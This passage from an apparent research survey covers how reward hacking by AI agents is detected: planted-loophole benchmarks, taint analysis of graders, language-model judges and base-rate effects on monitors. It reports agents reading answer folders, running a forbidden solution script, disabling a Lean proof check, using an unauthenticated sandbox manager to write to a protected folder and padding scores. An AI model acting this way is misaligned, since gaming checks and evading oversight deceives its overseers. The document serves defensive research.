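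An inferred rule that is too loose is harder to notice than one that is too strict, which at least produces a false alarm that someone can investigate. If most mature lending contracts had left out the debt check, LogicScan would have had no rule to apply to Euler Finance, and the lack of a warning would have looked like a clean result.

### Planting loopholes for agents to find

Designers of tests for AI agents can also set a boundary in advance. AuthorizationBench did this with authorization contracts, but needed an AI judge to decide whether an agent had crossed the boundary. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid the judge by planting loopholes and having software record any use of them.

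The experiment added a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. In some single-player games, it held a file with either the solution or source code that revealed a bug. In two-player games, one file showed the opponent's instructions, and another let the agent insert text into what the opponent read. Twelve models played five series of three games in each setting. The table shows the average share of series in which a model used the loophole at least once, and the range across models.

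| Planted loophole | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Solution file | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Bug in the game | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Altering what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The overall average was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's behaviour with one loophole was a poor predictor of its behaviour with another. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of series. In separate experiments, models generally hacked more as the puzzles got harder.

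*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 command-line and programming tasks. Each task's workspace contained an extra folder with the reference solution and the tests, and software logged every attempt to read or change those files. The researchers varied how much the instructions revealed about the loophole. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model accessed the files.

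| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be an information leak" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

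(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.) Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because designers usually don't know which loopholes their tasks contain. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose. Even an explicit rule left a gap. When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM 5.2 ran the solution script and reasoned that running a file might not count as reading it.

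### What a planted loophole measures

The log shows for certain that an agent accessed a file, but not whether the access violated the designers' intent. The game instructions didn't specify which files were off limits, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open one out of curiosity. The folder in the programming tasks held a note that they describe as a sign to keep out, but the note only explains what the files are for. Based on the log, one run without a warning counts as a hack, even though Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

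Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on true reward hacking, since agents may also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. This is true for the modified tasks if every access to the planted folder of answers counts as a hack, but not for the original tasks, which had no such folder.

Models may also behave differently with planted loopholes than with natural ones. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and an agent can pass only by violating the description, all four hacked at least 78% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming problems, none hacked more than 2%. GLM 5.2 hacked most often of the four when the loophole was a folder of answers, but least often on ImpossibleBench. In the exposure formula's terms, a model's propensity to use one loophole does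 little to predict its propensity to use another.

The timing of first hacks also suggests that an answer folder in plain view is a poor model of a loophole that an agent has to discover. With the vague warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run. In a collection of runs from public benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues found that the typical first attempt came 60% of the way through, after the agent had done some legitimate work. The comparison is inexact because the two studies define the first hack differently, and opening a file takes less effort than attacking a grader.

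### Following influence from the agent to the score

Zheng and colleagues adapted taint analysis to find loopholes that nobody planted. Taint analysis marks untrusted data and follows the mark through each operation. Their system, BenchShield, treats the agent as the untrusted source and the score as the thing to protect. For example, if the agent can change a settings file that the tests load, and the tests produce the score, there is a path from the agent to the score. BenchShield also traces protected information in the other direction, from the grader's answer key to the agent.

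The system divides a test run into stages, from setting up the workspace to releasing the results, and defines seven conditions for a trustworthy score. The examples in the table apply these conditions to the Easter task.

| Condition | How the Easter task could break it |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot see protected material | It can open the file of hidden test dates |
| The agent cannot control what belongs to the grader | It can edit the tests |
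| Only declared work reaches the grader | The tests load an extra file that the agent left behind |
| The score comes from the grader's own output | The system reads the score from a file the agent can write |
| Failures do not count as passes | A function that crashes the tests gets full marks |
| Nothing protected or outdated leaks between runs | A log from an earlier attempt reveals the hidden dates |
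| An accepted result means what the task intended | The three-row table passes |

The first six conditions are structural, meaning they concern who can see, change or pass on what. Zheng and colleagues wrote them as a formal model and used a program to check that safe configurations never reach a forbidden state. BenchShield can only flag the seventh condition for review.

A real exploit can break several conditions in turn. In one task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. The grader ran separately and rebuilt the project from scratch, so the agent could not tamper with it directly. The task allowed the agent to reach the grader only through its submission, but the submission included a setting that turned off the core check, and the grader accepted an invalid proof.

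To test the analysis, Zheng and colleagues drew on more than 31,000 public runs of three agent benchmarks and had people label 456 of them. Of these, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking. This share doesn't estimate how often agents hack, because the 456 runs weren't a random sample and people had deliberately elicited some of the exploits.

BenchShield then examined the task files without seeing the runs. On Terminal-Bench 3, the most varied of the benchmarks, it found the complete chain of broken conditions for 77% of the known exploits over five attempts, compared with 23% for BenchJack, an earlier scanner that looks for a fixed list of flaws. A single attempt averaged 66%. BenchShield was less good at naming the specific channel an exploit used, and did so for 43% of the links in these chains. The comparison may favour BenchShield somewhat, since the researchers scored both tools against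 its seven conditions.

Some routes don't appear in the task files, so analysing the task alone can't reveal them. One agent discovered that the software managing its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, accepted commands without a login. It used this to place a file in a folder it had no permission to change, but the grader rejected the file.

### Evidence from the run

An agent won't necessarily use an exposed path, as the two data-matching runs in the first section illustrate, so BenchShield also collects evidence while the agent works. The host, the system that runs the test, records events, including which files reached the grader and where the score came from. To answer questions of meaning, separate AI auditors each examine a small part of the evidence. They can add findings but can't alter the recorded events.

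BenchShield then gives one of four verdicts: the run passed its checks, a loophole existed but the agent didn't use it, the agent used or tried to use a forbidden route, or the evidence is inconclusive. In a test on 144 runs, it reached one of the first three verdicts in 126 and was right in 121 of those, or 96%. No run that contained an exploit passed the checks, but BenchShield wrongly flagged the agent in three honest runs. If the 18 inconclusive cases count as failures, its accuracy falls to 84%. The test also included 34 fairly easy cases, in which the run only executed the task's reference solution.

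Zheng and colleagues compare the 96% with 36% for a language model that saw the task, the agent's transcript and the result, but none of the host's records. The difference is less informative than it looks, partly because the 36% comes from a separate sample of 40 runs and the model had to answer yes or no, whereas BenchShield could decline to decide. The model also flagged 62.5% of the honest runs and only 35% of the dishonest ones, which is worse than guessing. Missing information alone would not usually produce that pattern, so the model may have applied a different standard from the people who labelled the runs.

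Host records are not always enough to reveal an exploit either. In one task, an agent had to write a program to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its program also rewrote the robot's description so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement pass the physics checks. The agent had edited only files it was allowed to edit, and the robot's description changed later, when the grader ran the program. One of the AI auditors caught the exploit by comparing the submitted program with the purpose of the task.

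Checking the recorded events took less than two minutes per run and needed no AI model. Including the auditors, the full process cost $5 to $10 per run.

### What isolation leaves open

Zheng and colleagues also estimated how many exploits ordinary security measures would have prevented. For each of six measures, they worked out which of the recorded routes it would have closed.

Running the grader in a separate environment was by far the most effective measure, closing the routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for each of the first four conditions. Hiding the grader's files until the agent had finished gave most of this benefit for the first condition, which suggests that many leaks were files left in the agent's workspace. Running the agent without administrator rights closed roughly half of the routes under the first two conditions. Blocking network access closed only about 2%, since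 most of the exploits ran on the agent's own machine.

These figures come from exploits that had already happened, and the researchers didn't let agents try again with the measures in place. An agent blocked from one exploit may look for another. In Zeng and colleagues' hardening study, for example, cheating often still succeeded after the graders moved to a separate workspace.

None of the six measures closed any routes under the fifth or seventh condition, because both depend on how the grader interprets what it receives. The fifth is usually an ordinary programming problem, which a developer can fix by making crashes count as failures. The seventh is harder to fix, because even a perfectly isolated grader will accept the three-row Easter table if its tests cover only three years.

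### Where the missing policy comes from

Taint analysis transfers well to the structural conditions because they are nearly the same for every task. No agent should be able to write its own score, and a tool can check for this without knowing much about the agent's job. In this respect the structural conditions resemble the memory errors that sanitizers detect. But judging whether an accepted result fulfils the task requires knowing what the designers want, as does deciding whether Ana may read invoice 1042.

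For access control, stating the policy clearly is often most of the task, because a rule such as "invoices are private" is easy to enforce. Agents tested on AnonVul also failed most often at working out the policy.

BenchShield also lets a task's designers state their policy in a file. For the data-matching task, the file lists the private labels, permits network use but forbids using the published copy of those labels, and includes the question of whether the agent inferred its answer from the records or copied it. This states the designers' intent about as clearly as possible, and the host can log a download of the forbidden file, but someone still has to judge how the agent arrived at a correct answer.

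Borrowing a rule from other tasks would carry the same risk as it does for smart contracts. Zheng and colleagues point out that a web page can be legitimate evidence in one task and a leaked answer in another. A rule against consulting outside sources, inferred from a hundred tasks with hidden answers, would wrongly flag an agent assigned to do research online.

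## Detecting gaps by judging the record of what happened

Systems can record what happened, for example in a log of visits to an invoice page or the trajectory of an agent's run. A person, a statistical model or a language model can then review the record and judge whether a user or agent violated the designers' intent. That judgment depends heavily on what the record contains.

### Learning from traffic who may open what

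Cloudflare's *New BOLA Vulnerability Detection for API Shield* (2025) announced a service that searches its customers' web traffic for signs of BOLA. According to Cloudflare, the service learns normal traffic patterns and flags, for example, sessions that request unusually many different record numbers. That would expose someone stepping through every invoice on the site, but if Ana opens just one of Ben's invoices, her session looks ordinary. InfoQ (2026) notes that this kind of detection needs enough traffic and a visible attack pattern.

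A method published in November 2026 is meant to catch single requests too. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* describes software that sits between a site and its users and has no access to the site's code, database or policy. The software uses past traffic to estimate whether the site's designers allow each combination of user, record and action, so permission to read an invoice doesn't count as permission to delete it.

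Suppose the site assigns invoice 1041 to Ana, and the invoice later appears on her own list. The software gives the assignment a weight of about 0.98 and the list about 0.95. It combines them as

1 − (1 − 0.98)(1 − 0.95) = 0.999.

The software treats Ana's access as confirmed if this figure is at least 0.75 and the evidence comes from at least two independent sources. Two observations from the same response count as one source. A successful visit to the invoice can't confirm Ana's permission. Evidence expires, and a clear sign that the site has withdrawn permission overrides it.

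The researchers tested the method on 64,400 simulated requests, 18% of them unauthorized. It flagged every unauthorized request, but also 33.65% of the legitimate ones, so only 39.5% of its alarms were correct. Nearly all the alarms flagged the request for review rather than blocking it. A simpler method, which treated a successful visit as proof of permission, flagged only 3.8% of legitimate requests but caught just a third of the unauthorized ones.

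The method flagged every legitimate request that had only one source of evidence or whose evidence had expired, but it raised no false alarms when two independent sources supported a user's access. A real site could therefore produce many more false alarms if its evidence is patchier, or fewer if its evidence is better.

Detection was perfect largely because the simulation never produced independent evidence in favour of an unauthorized user. A real site might produce such evidence by mistake, for instance by showing Ben's invoices on Ana's list. When the researchers required only one source instead of two, false alarms fell to 15.4% and the method still caught everything. They warn that this doesn't show one source is safe, because their simulated attackers never planted misleading evidence. They haven't yet tested the method on an independently built application.

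### What held-out tests and judges miss

For reward hacking, the record may be a whole trajectory or only the finished work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting hacks on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could edit both the tests in its folder and the script that ran them. The three methods were held-out tests (30% of each problem's tests, up to ten), a check for changes to the test files, and language-model judges that read the problem and the final program. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

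Three commercial coding agents wrote 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, and three were rough shortcuts, such as always returning 0 for large inputs. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

Held-out tests also missed some hacks. On nine problems, the original tests rejected valid answers or contained mistakes. Across these nine, each of the three agents produced one hack that passed every held-out test. On the other 145 problems, three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test. The researchers had drawn the held-out tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so the held-out tests could not catch errors that the whole collection missed.

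Some agents hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests. Researchers who examine only passing programs would miss these attempts.

Checking for edited files caught one run in which Gemini had changed the test script, although its final program was correct. The check also raised alarms when Gemini deleted the script after passing, apparently to tidy up. It can't detect hard-coded answers, because they leave the test files unchanged.

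The language-model judges did best. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. The two hacks it missed elsewhere both involved a problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 had not received the tests, so a program written to match the wrong answer could look like an honest mistake. These results are based on only 12 hacks among 308 programs. People also didn't review most of the programs that no method had flagged, so the judges may have missed other hacks.

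### Judging runs side by side

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether judges detect reward hacks better when they can compare runs. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 simulated coding sessions, about half of which include a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, including the user's messages, and three software engineers checked them.

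The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it saw suspicious and ordinary sessions together. These scores are the paper's "detection rate", which penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, so 63% doesn't mean that the judge caught 63% of the hacks. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, it never flagged an honest one, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it judged them in groups of ten.

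Judges also named the type of hack more accurately when more of the answers in the group were honest. Comparing answers may therefore be least useful for monitoring training once a hack has spread to most of the model's answers.

Even with other sessions for comparison, judges tended to dismiss hard-coded values and other crude implementations as poor engineering. More explicit instructions did not change this. The judges also excused hacks when the simulated user had accepted the work or the agent had admitted its shortcomings. A user's acceptance can be evidence of intent, but a client may accept the three-row Easter table without noticing that it stops at 2026.

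### Telling a hack from an honest failure

Honest failures are hard for a judge to tell from cheating because both can earn a higher score than the work deserves. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studies a task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent's score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing required orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. An agent that records the wrong quantities by honest mistake can also get full marks.

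To label the runs, Kezendirane replayed each one and calculated what the score would have been without the manipulation. Several monitors then judged 60 runs from a small model. The table shows the monitors' results on the 14 runs with an attempted exploit and the 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked about any manipulation of the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
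| Llama 3.1 8B, given a checklist of the two known tricks | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, asked about any manipulation of the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the small Llama model's instructions mostly traded missed exploits for false alarms, while Gemini was better at separating exploits from non-exploits. The size of Gemini's advantage is uncertain because there were only 14 exploit attempts. The fixed rules did best because they encode the two tricks that count as exploits in the study.

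Kezendirane then tried a trick that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. An agent that has completed two of four required orders scores 50%. If it adds two unrelated orders and completes them, its score rises to 67% with no progress on the required work. Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly, but it didn't flag any of the five runs that used the trick, or any of 25 more in a repeat of the test. It missed them even when its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

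The Llama model flagged all 25 new runs and none of the 25 similar honest ones. But its explanations described things that hadn't happened, such as the removal of required orders, so its success is poor evidence that it identified the trick.

Training a judge on known hacks doesn't reliably solve this problem. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on five collections of examples and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each collection served once as the test. The model's ability to rank hacks above honest work improved on five collections but fell sharply on the other.

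### Why the results differ so much

As a judge, GPT-5 made only one known error on the EvilGenie problems that were sound, while the judge that saw only transcripts in BenchShield's tests was right 36% of the time. The two judges had different evidence and looked for different kinds of hack.

The EvilGenie judges read the finished program, where a hard-coded answer is visible. For BenchShield's tests, Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that required evidence from the run. Their transcript-only judge lacked the host's records, and even a capable judge can't recover a fact that the transcript omits. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark with shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, gives its judges more evidence, including records of the agent's file reads and writes and its calls to the scoring program, as well as recomputed scores.

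Quan and colleagues offer a more direct comparison because they gave the same judges the same instructions on all six collections. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash each correctly judged about 93% of roughly 5,000 examples. But on TRACE and one other collection of long runs in which agents used tools, the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest. The collections also differed in the type of hack and how people had labelled the runs, so length may not be the cause.

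Accuracy also varied by type of hack within the examples. Those four judges were right on at least 98% of the examples of tampering with the code that computes the reward. They were right on between 54% and 72% of the examples where an agent interfered with its surroundings, for example by altering a time limit, though there were only 43 of these.

An agent's written reasoning can also be useful evidence. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that a judge detected hacks less accurately without the agent's reasoning. But the benefit depends on the judge. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash did slightly worse and GPT-5 Nano did no differently, but a much smaller Qwen model improved. The agent's justifications may have persuaded or distracted the small model.

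Judges also need a record that the agent can't rewrite, unlike some of the trajectories from the Hugging Face attack.

### When violations are rare

About half of the TRACE sessions contain a hack, compared with roughly 4% of the programs used to test the EvilGenie judges. The share may be lower still in everyday use. When hacks are rarer, a larger share of a judge's alarms are false, even if its error rates stay the same.

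Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain a violation, and a detector flags 90% of the runs with violations and 5% of those without. It then flags 90 of the 100 runs with violations and 495 of the 9,900 without. Only 90 of the 585 flagged runs, or about 15%, contain a violation.

In general, if *p* is the share of runs with a violation, *t* the share of violations caught and *f* the share of honest runs flagged, the share of alarms that are correct is

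*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A monitor with a 90% detection rate can still raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors of language models, discusses the common mistake of overlooking this, known as the base-rate fallacy.

The traffic monitor's alarms were right 39.5% of the time when 18% of requests were unauthorized. By the same calculation, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be right if only 1% of requests were unauthorized and its error rates stayed the same.

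Reward-hacking judges face the same problem outside balanced benchmarks. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with a METR study that found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5. They report that METR's detection method missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, the method would raise 15 correct alarms and about 35 false ones across the 789 runs.

Human readers also misjudge these records. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people judged whether an AI had sabotaged the research it was assigned. They considered sabotage at least 50% likely in 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and in 17 of 49 honest ones. If only 1% of assignments were sabotaged and people flagged them at the same rates, only 1.6% of the flagged assignments would be sabotaged. This figure is an illustration, because people might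 be less suspicious if they knew sabotage was that rare.

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the type of honest run it is tested against. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector gave a hijacked run a higher suspicion score than an honest one about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were hijacked, 11.7% of its alarms were correct if all the honest runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% if all the honest runs were hard cases. A detector tested only against successful, well-behaved runs could therefore perform worse than expected on the honest failures that Kezendirane studied.

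When violations are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few violations. In the example with 10,000 runs, catching all 100 violations would raise the share of correct alarms from 15% to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

Another option is to check every alarm a second time. If the second check had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, 81 violations and about 25 honest runs would still be flagged, so about three-quarters of those alarms would be correct. A second language model reading the same transcript is unlikely to be that independent. On TRACE, three of the best judges agreed about 91% of the time, and Deshpande and colleagues found that judges tended to excuse the same kinds of hack. A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the host's record of what the grader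 read or, on the invoicing site, Ben's answer when someone asks whether he shared invoice 1042.
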